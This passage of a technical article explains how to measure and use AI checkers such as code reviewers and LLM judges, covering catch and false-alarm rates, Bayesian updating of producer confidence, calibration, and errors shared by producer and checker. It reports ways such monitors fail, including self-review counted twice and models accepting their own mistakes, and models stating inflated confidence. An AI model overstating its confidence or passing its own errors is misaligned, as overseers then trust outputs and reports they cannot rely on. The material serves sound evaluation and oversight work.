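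Catch rates also vary by type of error within a task. *HALLMARK* found that most language models catch nearly all citations with placeholder authors or an invented venue. Almost every model did worst on citations of real papers with the authors swapped or a word or two of the title changed, because detecting these errors requires exact knowledge of the paper. In the study of planted errors in Claude's work, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing features. If a producer stops making the obvious kinds of error, the checker's overall catch rate will fall even if its rate for each kind stays the same.

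### Flagging thresholds

Most checkers can catch more errors by flagging more outputs. In a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz explained that GPT-5 finds many of the errors in a code change when told to report every possible issue, but many of its comments are wrong. When it is told to report only serious bugs that the developer would certainly fix, a larger share of its comments are right, but it misses more errors.

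OpenAI's rule for when a comment is worth posting, described earlier, can be turned into a threshold. Let P be the probability that the reported bug is real, S the saving from fixing it, V the cost of checking the comment and D the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth posting when

P × S − V − (1 − P) × D > 0, or P > (V + D) / (S + D).

Suppose checking a comment takes one hour and a false alarm does a further two hours' worth of damage. If a missed bug typically wastes ten hours, the reviewer should comment whenever P, the probability that the bug is real, is above 3/12, or 25%. In a throwaway script where a missed bug wastes three hours, the threshold is 3/5, or 60%. The same model will catch a smaller share of the script's bugs, even if it is just as good at recognising them.

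OpenAI also needs different thresholds for flagging mistakes in training and in deployment. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the automated checks used to train code-writing models should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. These checks can also use extra information about the task. The deployed reviewer favours precision and has to infer what developers intended. A catch rate measured during training would therefore probably overstate the deployed reviewer's catch rate.

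### Access and budget

Better information can raise the catch rate without raising the false-alarm rate. Many earlier code reviewers saw only the lines that had changed, but a change that looks correct by itself may break something elsewhere in the program. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

But extra information can raise a checker's false-alarm rate. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 working from memory caught 83.7% of fabricated citations, with a false-alarm rate of 41.1%. When it could look up each citation in three databases, it caught 96.7%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99.0% with a different lookup tool, but its false-alarm rate was about 3.4 times its rate without the tool. The models tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found no match, although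 each database lacks many real papers.

The same tool worked much better when it ran first and passed only the uncertain cases to Sonnet. That arrangement also caught 99.0% of fabricated citations, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. The tool's developers built it alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound. The result still suggests that much of the problem was how the model used the searches.

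In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, all four reviewers found a smaller share of the planted errors when they could see the original request. The study didn't test these differences, which range from about one to five percentage points, so they may be noise. Reviewers who see the request may check the work against it and pay less attention to problems it doesn't mention, as the study also suggests.

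A larger reasoning budget can also help. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation the reviewer could use and measured how many known issues it found in OpenAI's own code. With a small fraction of the tokens the code's producer had used, the reviewer still found a large share of the known serious issues. Additional budget mostly reduced false alarms. At every budget, the reviewer found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex's code, and cutting the budget hurt its performance more on Codex's code.

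The test set contained only issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and humans had confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that this test set can't show whether a reviewer's new findings are correct. It also leaves out issues that both the earlier reviewer and the humans missed, so the measured recall is probably higher than the true catch rate. This affects the comparison between human and Codex code a little less, because both sets of issues came from the same process, but the known issues in one set may still have been easier to catch.

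The reviewer and Codex share an underlying model, so both should improve together. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer remains similarly effective on code written by Codex and by humans, since 53% of its comments on human code lead to a change, compared with 46% on Codex's code. Those two rates could stay this close even if the reviewer missed a growing share of Codex's errors.

More reasoning doesn't always help. In a small test on 100 citations, *HALLMARK* found that larger thinking budgets didn't improve F1 once the model had enough room to finish its answer. Longer reasoning probably can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned, such as who wrote a paper.

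### What the gate does with the verdict

In Zhang and colleagues' study of an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore, the catch rate depended more on the software around the judge than on the judge itself. The gate caught 2 of 9 patterns (95% interval 6% to 55%) and none of 23 defects (0% to 14%), but both samples are small.

A language model scored each conversation, pass or fail, on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, used the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. But the gate used neither the scores nor the notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate reported 121 failures, and in all of them the agent had returned nothing.

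The scoring categories also fit the defects poorly. The judge wrote 125 notes in 220 conversations, and 114 of them described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming the order. No category covered those problems, and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring patterns across several batches, and the judge had no category for half of them.

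A better judge wouldn't have raised the catch rate of a gate set up this way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failure was mostly in routing, because the judge had often noticed the defects. They suggest adding the missing categories and letting defects in them fail a conversation.

A gate that blocked every conversation with a note might work less well than hoped. The judge wrote a note in 57% of the 220 conversations. Two annotators independently read a sample of 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and together they found defects in only 16, or 20%. If that sample is typical, most of the conversations the gate blocked would be sound, unless both annotators missed many defects. The gap between the two rates also makes the notes weaker evidence that the judge could tell faulty conversations from sound ones.

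Some of the defects are hard to see without the whole conversation. In one test, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order. The correct reply depends on what the customer ordered earlier. Zhang and colleagues' judge did better on errors contained in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language.

All the data come from one company's agent with one coffee brand. A program generated the conversations, which by design include many complicated situations where defects span several turns, so the rates could be quite different for ordinary customers. A team can quickly check its own system for the wiring problem by feeding in a few outputs with obvious errors and seeing whether the gate blocks them.

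### When to measure again

A change to the checker is much easier to handle than a change to the producer, because the old outputs and their labels are still valid. If a team rewrites the checker's prompt, changes its threshold or gives it a new tool, the team can run the new checker on the same outputs and recalculate c and f without labelling anything new. The errors should come from a random sample or be weighted to account for how they were sampled. A set containing only errors that the old checker caught would make most changes look harmful, because it would leave out any errors that only the new checker catches.

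Even small changes to a prompt's wording justify a new run. *HALLMARK* tested four versions of a prompt with four models on 150 citations. The wording alone changed the models' false-alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points, but hardly affected their ranking. A published comparison may therefore help a team choose a checker, but the team shouldn't use the published rates in its own calculations. If the team uses the stored outputs to improve the prompt, it should set some aside for the final measurement, since a prompt tuned on a set of errors tends to do unusually well on them.

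The checker can also change even if the team changes nothing. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on *HALLMARK* rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and Sonnet 4.6's from 12.7% to 16.1%. The researchers attribute this to drift in the hosted services they used to run the models. A team using a hosted model should probably rerun its stored set on a schedule, as well as after every announced update.

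A new producer requires new labels, because the checker now has to catch different errors. If the new producer is stronger, the old catch rate is probably too high. A large drop takes relatively few labels to detect. Suppose the old rate was 68% and the checker catches only 3 of the first 20 errors found in a random sample of the new producer's work. Wilson's 95% interval for the new rate is 5% to 36%, so the old rate is clearly out of date. At a 5% base error rate, finding 20 errors takes about 400 labels. A smaller drop takes many more labels to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, the team would need about 350 errors from each producer, or about 7,000 random labels for each at the same base error rate.

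New kinds of work also need new labels, even with the same producer and checker. *HALLMARK* tested its models on citations to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%, apparently because it flagged papers it didn't recognise. The rates for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have more recent training data, changed by less than one point. Those two models may have seen the papers in training, so their rates could also rise on later papers.

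If only the proportions of familiar tasks change, the team may not need new labels, because it can weight each task's catch rate by that task's share of the errors. A change in the base error rate doesn't require a new catch rate either, as long as the kinds of error stay the same. But if the error rate falls because the producer has improved, there is reason to suspect that the remaining errors are harder to catch.

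## Updating producer confidence after a pass or a flag

Once a team has measured the checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate for its current producer, it can calculate how much a single verdict should change its confidence in an output. Suppose the producer gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 outputs and is well calibrated, so 900 are right. The checker flags 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones.

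| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Right | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 passed outputs, 810 are right, so a pass raises the probability that an output is right from 90% to 96.4%. Of the 160 flagged outputs, 90 are right, so a flagged output still has a 56% chance of being right. Discarding every flagged output would therefore remove more right outputs than wrong ones. This happens because right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, while the checker is only seven times as likely to flag a wrong output as a right one.

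Writing the same counts as shares gives Bayes' rule for each verdict:

P(right given pass) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

P(right given flag) = pf / [pf + (1 − p)c]

Both formulas assume conditional independence, so they hold only if the checker catches the same share of errors whether or not the producer was confident. That is often untrue. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) instead models each error as having its own chance of being missed.

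### Errors among all outputs and errors among passes

In the example, 30 of the 840 passed outputs are wrong, which is 3.6%. Multiplying the base error rate by the share of errors that the checker misses, (1 − p)(1 − c), gives 10% × 30%, or 3%. This understates the error rate among passed outputs because it is the share of all 1,000 outputs that are wrong and passed.

The gap is small here because the checker passes most of the work, but it grows when a checker rejects many right outputs. On coding tasks, the verifier programs in *VerifierBench* accepted 40.2% of valid work, averaged over the 19 models that wrote them. If a checker accepts 40% of right outputs and catches 90% of errors, it passes 37% of all outputs at p = 90%. The error rate among those passes is 2.7%, but the shortcut gives 1%.

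The 3.6% figure applies if the team discards flagged outputs. It also applies if the producer keeps trying until an attempt passes, as Lu and colleagues note, provided every attempt has the same chance of being right.

The 3% figure is correct if someone repairs the flagged outputs and keeps them in use. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) derives a more general version. If each repair of a wrong output succeeds with probability ρ and repairs never introduce new errors, the final error rate is (1 − p)(1 − ρc). With ρ = 0.8, the rate is 4.4%. Imperfect repairs can therefore leave a higher error rate than discarding everything flagged, but the team keeps the 90 right outputs that it would have discarded.

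### The odds form

The update is easier to do in odds, which are the probability that an output is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The formulas become

odds after a pass = p/(1 − p) × (1 − f)/(1 − c)

odds after a flag = p/(1 − p) × f/c

The multiplier (1 − f)/(1 − c) is the likelihood ratio of a pass. In the example it is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so a pass raises the odds from 9:1 to 27:1, which is again 96.4%. A flag divides the odds by 7, lowering them to 9:7.

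In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) states the rule for pipelines in which one system generates answers and another verifies them, and calls it the verification odds law. It is Bayes' rule in odds form, which makes it obvious that a single pass can't improve the odds by more than the checker's likelihood ratio, however the producer arrived at its output.

The next table gives the probability that a passed output is right when the false-alarm rate is 10%.

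| Confidence before the check | c = 10% | c = 50% | c = 70% | c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 64.3% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 87.8% | 92.3% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.2% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

In the column where c is 10%, a pass doesn't change confidence in the output, because the checker flags right and wrong outputs equally often. The same holds for any checker with c equal to f. One that flags 90% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones has a high catch rate, but the outputs it passes are no more reliable than the ones it was given. If c is lower than f, a pass lowers confidence in the output, and Aksu points out that the team could then use the checker by reversing its verdicts.

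The text-to-SQL scoring system that Venkat and Anjali tested was nearly useless for updating confidence in an answer. It withheld 43.7% of wrong answers and 35.7% of right ones, so learning that it had shown an answer multiplied the odds that the answer was right by only 1.14.

The value of a pass depends mostly on the catch rate. If the checker in the example stopped raising false alarms, the likelihood ratio of a pass would rise only from 3 to 3.3, but if it caught 90% of errors, the ratio would be 9. The false-alarm rate matters more for a flag. If f were halved to 5%, a flag would divide the odds by 14 instead of 7.

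On *HALLMARK*, letting GPT-5.1 look up citations made its passes much more trustworthy, raising the likelihood ratio of a pass from 3.6 to about 16. The lookups didn't improve its flags, which roughly halved the odds either way.

Two outputs that pass the same check can deserve very different amounts of trust. For the earlier checker, with c at 60% and f at 4%, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.4. After a pass, a code change that the producer marked at 99% is 99.6% likely to be right, and one marked at 59% is about 78% likely.

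Some checkers also give a confidence score with their verdict. To use it, a team can replace the multiplier with the share of right outputs that get a particular verdict and score, divided by the share of wrong outputs that get the same verdict and score. Sometimes the score adds no useful information. On *HALLMARK*, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a median confidence of 0.95 both when their verdicts were correct and when they were wrong.

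### Where producer confidence comes from

The easiest way to get p is to ask the producer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 in the same reply. This works even without access to a model's internals, but the stated number may partly reflect the prompt's wording.

Producer confidence can also be estimated from token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining these probabilities in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, using five small open models and sets of mathematics word problems. The probabilities of the final answer's tokens were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct, because a model that has already reasoned its way to a wrong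 number assigns that number a high probability. Averaging over the whole solution gave better calibration for every model and dataset, though the confidence intervals sometimes overlapped.

An average token probability has to be converted into a probability of success, because an average of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), for example, averages token probabilities over everything an agent writes before its final submission and fits a curve from that average to the probability of success.

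If the producer can attempt a task several times, p can be the share of attempts that give the same answer. If eight of ten attempts agree, confidence in that answer is 80%. A producer that makes the same mistake every time will have high confidence in a wrong answer, so this estimate needs calibrating too. In *Mind the Generation Process*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) instead measure the share of attempts that match a known answer and train the model to predict it.

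Agreement is harder to measure for code, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) compared how well five signals tracked correctness in three small code models. The best signal was the share of repeated attempts that passed a set of tests. Its correlation with correctness was about 0.8 for two of the models and 0.3 for the third. Stated confidence and the signals based on token probabilities did worse. The comparison favours the test pass rate, though, because tests also decided which programs counted as correct.

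### Calibrating confidence on labelled outputs

A team can calibrate p with the same labelled sample it used to estimate c and f, but has to weight the labels so they represent the outputs before the check. In the earlier sample of 200 flags and 400 passes, each labelled flag should count as four outputs and each labelled pass as 23. Without those weights, the base error rate would appear to be 21% instead of 6.6%.

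The simplest method is binning, which groups outputs by stated confidence and replaces each output's confidence with the share of its group that was right. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, Anthropic's Fable 5 was right on 95% of the 97 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more, but on only 13 of the 20 with a stated confidence of 80 to 89. Binning would therefore replace a stated 85% with 65%.

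Small bins give rough estimates. The 95% Wilson interval for 13 out of 20 is 43% to 82%, and the true uncertainty is greater because some questions were answered more than once. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten outputs per bin, but a bin with only ten would have an even wider interval.

Platt scaling uses all the labels to fit one smooth curve. When the team applies it to the logarithm of the stated odds, it amounts to

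calibrated odds = eᵇ × (stated odds)ᵃ

where a and b are the values that best fit the labels. If a is 0.5 and b is zero, the calibrated odds are the square root of the stated odds, so 95% becomes 81% and 99% becomes 91%. A stated confidence of 100% has infinite odds, so the team has to cap it first.

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero. It can't turn a confidence above 50% into one below 50%, which is a problem if the producer is confident but usually wrong. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared the two methods by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of outputs in each. For a small Llama model answering factual questions, temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.57 to 0.30, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01.

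Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. If a more confident group is less accurate than the group below it, the method merges them. Fable 5 was right on its one answer with stated confidence below 60, on four of the five from 60 to 79, and on 13 of the 20 from 80 to 89. Isotonic regression would merge these groups and give all 26 answers a confidence of 69%.

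*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cautions that this flexibility makes isotonic regression more prone to overfitting. Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labelled examples, but that the fitted curves transferred unevenly between datasets and models. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling performed about equally well. The choice of method probably matters less than having labels for the team's own producer and tasks.

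### How well calibrated current models are

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked agents built on the same models how likely each patch was to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its patches were correct. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but a large gap remained between the estimates and the share of patches that were correct.

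Platt scaling cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but GPT's confidence still barely separated right patches from wrong ones. It was higher for a randomly chosen right patch than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Platt scaling can't fix this because it normally leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, as *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) explains. After calibration, most patches must have had a confidence not far from 35%, which is accurate on average but is little help in judging any particular patch.

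More recent models can still be overconfident. In Sánchez's test with only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 83% of the time. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on its most confident answers, with a stated confidence of 94.5% and an accuracy of 94.8%. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, its accuracy on such answers fell to 89%, while its confidence hardly changed. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the automatic grader, which sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million".

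The gap was much larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures that it had at least an even chance of resolving. On the 87 that were valid and still open, its average forecast was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). The forecasts were still useful for ranking, since a resolved conjecture had a higher forecast than an unresolved one about 71% of the time. But the model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so its confidence in a finished proof could be better or worse calibrated.

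Some models are underconfident. In all four categories of the 200 multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often than its stated confidence implied. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (one for a right answer, zero for a wrong one). Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing.

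Calibration also depends on the task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy was within one percentage point of its confidence when it was most confident, but the Codex version of the same model was 38 points too confident about its patches. A team therefore can't rely on a calibration result published for a different kind of work.

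### The cost of miscalibration

Suppose a producer states 95% confidence in outputs that are right only 80% of the time, and the checker again has c at 70% and f at 10%. A pass triples the odds that an output is right. Starting from the stated 95%, the odds rise from 19:1 to 57:1, which gives an error rate of 1.7%. Starting from the true 80%, they rise from 4:1 to 12:1, which gives an error rate of 7.7%.

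The check does not correct the overconfidence, because it multiplies the true and the stated odds by the same factor. The checker would need to catch about 94% of errors to bring the error rate down to the 1.7% that the team thinks it has.

The gap is larger for GPT-5.6 Sol in Sánchez's test. With the same invented checker, the model's stated confidence of 98.5% implies an error rate of 0.5% after a pass, while its measured accuracy of 83% implies 6.4%, almost 13 times as high.

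Overconfidence also makes people too willing to overrule flags. If the team believes the stated 95%, ignoring a flag looks reasonable because the flagged output seems to have a 73% chance of being right, when the true chance is 36%.

### Counting the same check twice

Stated confidence may already include the result of a check that the producer ran on itself. Suppose that 80% of a producer's first drafts are right. It reviews each draft with c at 70% and f at 10%, delivers only those that pass, and correctly states 92% confidence in them. The team then runs a separate checker that uses the same model and prompt and reaches the same verdicts, so it passes everything. If the team multiplies the odds by three again for this second pass, it will conclude that 2.7% of the outputs are wrong, when 7.7% still are.

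Aksu proves a general version of this. If verifiers all judge from the same evidence, their combined decision can't be more reliable than the best decision possible from that evidence, no matter how many verifiers a team adds. A second check can still help if the first one used the evidence badly, but the team can't assume it will help as much as an independent check.

A confidence figure can already contain a check, though this isn't always obvious. One common measure, p(True), comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true. The confidence is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This is a self-review, as are the estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected after the agents had finished their patches. In Rakasi and colleagues' study, the strongest signal came from running tests, so a checker that ran the same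 tests would add little to that signal.

To avoid double counting, a team should measure c and f on the outputs the producer delivers after any self-check. If the separate checker only repeats the self-check, it will catch almost none of the remaining errors, so its passes will have almost no weight in the formula. Measuring on planted errors doesn't prevent double counting, because the producer never had a chance to catch them. If the producer also delivers outputs that failed its self-check, with a lower stated confidence, the team needs separate values of c and f for those that passed and those that failed.

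## When confident errors are harder to catch

A checker probably catches a smaller share of the producer's confident errors than of its unconfident ones, but the simple update assumes that the share is the same at every level of confidence. If a question has an obvious but mistaken reading, the producer will probably answer it with high confidence, and a checker that reads the question the same way will pass the answer. When the producer is guessing, its answer is more likely to look doubtful to the checker too.

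Suppose a producer gives 95% confidence to 700 of 1,000 outputs and 70% to the other 300, and is well calibrated at both levels. The checker never flags a right output. It catches 30% of the errors in the confident group and 80% in the other. (The fractions in the table are averages.)

| Producer confidence | Outputs | Wrong | Caught | Missed | Wrong among passes | Prediction from the overall catch rate |
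|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 35 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 7.9% | 12.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | 82.5 | 42.5 | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The overall catch rate is 82.5 out of 125, or 66%. A team that applies this rate to both groups will expect half the actual number of errors among the confident passes and too many among the less confident ones. These mistakes cancel over the whole batch, so an audit of all the passes together would find the predicted 4.6% error rate and reveal neither mistake.

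Confident outputs contain 28% of the errors before the check and 58% of those that remain after it. The overall catch rate also depends on how often the producer is confident. If the producer reported 95% confidence in 900 outputs and 70% in 100, and was still calibrated, the overall catch rate would fall from 66% to 50%, even though the catch rate at each confidence level would stay the same.

### Evidence from language models

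Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, about 7,200 trivia questions and recorded its stated confidence. They then showed Gemma each answer and asked whether it was correct. Gemma flagged only 32% of its wrong answers, along with 2% of its right ones. A randomly chosen missed error had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen caught error about 74% of the time.

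This kind of figure, called the AUROC, is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, counting ties as half. A useless score gets 0.5. In the invented example, the AUROC for separating missed errors from caught ones is 0.72, close to Gemma's 0.74. So a gap as wide as 30% versus 80% is realistic for at least one model that checks its own answers.

Kumaran and colleagues trace the link to a signal that the model forms just after it finishes an answer, which affects both the confidence it states and its later verdict. The probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted whether an answer was right about as well as stated confidence did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74), but unlike stated confidence, they did not predict which wrong answers Gemma flagged (0.48). A single catch rate might therefore work if p comes from token probabilities, even where it fails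 for stated confidence. The result is for short factual answers without reasoning, so a team would have to test it on its own outputs.

Models also tend to repeat a misreading when they check answers to questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written each one. A model had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer it had written itself, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how easy each error was to accept.

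Confidence based on agreement has the same weakness. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and separated the errors the model repeated every time from those that varied. It tested four open models, now old, on two sets of factual questions. Asking a model whether its own answer was true distinguished right answers from varying errors better than from repeated ones, by 0.09 to 0.15 in AUROC. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If that also holds for current models, then as a producer improves, a growing share of its errors will be confident ones.

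A different model may not share these errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error, Llama-3.1-70B also repeated that error on only 9.6%. But this may simply be because Llama is much larger and could answer more of the questions correctly. The figure also isn't an estimate of how many of these errors Llama would miss, because a model can accept another model's error even if it wouldn't make that error itself.

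### Measuring the catch rate at each level of confidence

The simplest remedy is to sort outputs into bands by producer confidence and measure the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f in each band. The false-alarm rate may also differ between bands, since a checker could flag correct outputs more often when the producer was unsure.

It is hard to find enough confident errors to measure their catch rate. To estimate the 30% catch rate in the example to within 10 percentage points, the team needs about 80 errors, so it must label about 1,600 random outputs from the confident band. For the 80% catch rate in the other band, it needs only about 200 labels. A team that wants a catch rate for each band therefore has a reason to label more confident passes than it would for the overall rate alone. Planted errors can't replace the missing ones, because the producer's confidence was in the correct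 output, before the error was planted.

If a band contains few labelled errors, the team can use partial pooling, which moves the band's catch rate part of the way towards the overall rate. With n labelled errors in the band, k of them caught, and an overall catch rate of C, the estimate is

(k + mC) / (n + m)

where m sets how strongly the overall rate pulls. Suppose a random sample contains 10 confident errors, of which the checker caught 3, and 40 others, of which it caught 32. The overall rate is 70%. With m = 10, the estimates are 50% for the confident band and 78% for the other.

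The choice of m matters a good deal. For an output with 95% producer confidence, the error rate after a pass is 3.6% if the team uses the band's own catch rate of 30%, 2.6% with partial pooling and 1.6% with the overall catch rate. Setting m to 10 means assuming that catch rates vary between bands with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Two bands are too few to check this assumption, so the team has to rely on judgement. Since the worry is about confident errors, a small m is safer.

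With more labels, the team can replace the bands with a logistic regression:

log odds that the output is right = β₀ + β₁x + β₂v + β₃xv

Here x is the logarithm of the producer's odds, and v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. The last term, the interaction, lets the effect of a verdict depend on the producer's confidence. If p is calibrated and neither c nor f depends on it, β₁ is 1 and β₃ is 0, and the model reduces to the simple update.

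Fitting this model is the same as fitting one Platt curve to the passes and another to the flags. For the passes in the example, the curve is

odds after a pass = 8.3 × (odds before)^0.40

while the simple update with a 66% catch rate multiplies the odds by 2.9 whatever they were. The fitted curve gives the correct error rates at 95% and 70%, but extending it further is risky. For an output at 99%, it gives 98.1% after a pass. That is impossible for this checker, because a pass can't lower the probability if the checker never flags right outputs.

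The team should therefore test the model on outputs that weren't used to fit it, and keep the interaction only if it improves those predictions. Leaving out whole projects or databases is a stricter test than leaving out random outputs, since errors within one project are often alike.

### Agreement between samples in text-to-SQL

In their text-to-SQL study, Venkat and Anjali use agreement to measure producer confidence. GPT-5.1 answered each question five times, and the user saw the first answer. Agreement is the share of the five answers whose query results match the first answer's result, including the first answer itself, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1 whenever the first answer has a result.

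The designed score, which withheld many right answers in the planted-error tests, already included an entropy-based measure of agreement. It measured how concentrated the five results were, not whether they matched the answer shown to the user. When four results agree and one differs, the measure is about 0.69 even if the user sees the one that differs. Measuring agreement with the shown answer instead raised the AUROC by less than 0.02, so this flaw was minor.

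The score lost most of its signal in the next step, which took the lower of the agreement measure and a checklist score. The checklist score was zero if a language-model judge reported any unsupported claim, even in the commentary around the answer. GPT-5.1 made many such claims because it was prompted to add comparisons and interpretation. On BIRD, the benchmark used for the planted-error tests, the judge reported unsupported claims in 30% of answers, but 71.9% of those answers were right, compared with 72.9% overall. The step therefore replaced the agreement measure with zero for those answers because of a warning unrelated to correctness. On Spider, the study's second benchmark, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.725 for the agreement measure alone to 0.565 after this step.

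Venkat and Anjali used the BIRD results to write a simpler rule, in which agreement is the score and other checks can only lower it. The system shows an answer without a warning if at least four of the five results agree and no check finds a problem. It adds a warning if three agree, and withholds the answer if two or fewer do. It also withholds the answer if a check finds a non-existent table, a bad join or a placeholder code treated as a value, and adds a warning for milder problems.

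They fixed the rule, its thresholds and their hypotheses before generating any Spider answers. The new rule's AUROC was 0.725, up from 0.566 for the designed score, and the 95% interval for the gain is 0.10 to 0.22. The share of right answers withheld fell from 49.0% to 8.8%. Some of that drop came from withholding less overall, since the share of wrong answers withheld also fell, from 54.8% to 35.6%. But the new rule is still clearly better, because the designed score would have had to withhold about 31% of right answers to withhold 35.6% of wrong ones.

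The test has some weaknesses. Only 73 of the 983 labelled Spider answers were wrong, and Venkat and Anjali rebuilt the answering system and its prompts after registering the rule. They kept the registration in a private repository without an independent timestamp. They also founded the company that develops the product. But they do report unfavourable results, including that agreement alone had a slightly higher AUROC (0.749) than their registered rule.

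Of the 73 wrong answers, 40 were confident, meaning that at least four of the five results agreed. The additional checks moved 9 of these 40 to a warning and withheld none. They also lowered the status of 157 of the 849 confident right answers. Counting a warning as a catch, the catch rate c was 23% and the false-alarm rate f was 18%. The interval for c is 12% to 38%, which includes f, so it's unclear whether the checks are any more likely to flag a confident error than a confident right answer. They did better in a second run on BIRD, where c was 43% and f was 22% for confident answers.

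After reviewers asked for another comparison, Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 read each answer and its queries and estimate the probability that the answer was right. They didn't show it the other samples. The average of this probability and the agreement among the samples had an AUROC of 0.837 on Spider, and it also beat agreement alone in both BIRD runs. A judge already in the system, which listed problems but didn't estimate a probability, reached only 0.625 on Spider.

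These AUROCs depend heavily on the labels. GPT-5.4 decided which answers were right, and two people who checked ten of its decisions agreed with all ten, which is too few to validate the rest. The benchmark's own rule, execution match, needs no model's judgement and counts an answer as right only if its result is identical to the reference. It is too strict in some ways, since it rejects 0.83 when the reference has 83%. On the same 983 answers, the two sets of labels give these AUROCs:

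| Score on Spider | Labels from GPT-5.4 | Execution match |
|---|---|---|
| Designed score | 0.566 | 0.557 |
| Registered rule | 0.725 | 0.663 |
| Agreement alone | 0.749 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 0.805 | 0.605 |
| Average of agreement and judge | 0.837 | about 0.67 |

The registered rule still beats the designed score under execution match, but by 0.11 instead of 0.16. The benefit of adding the judge to agreement shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03, with an interval that just includes zero. The judge and the labeller are both OpenAI models, so some of the judge's apparent skill may come from tendencies it shares with the labeller.

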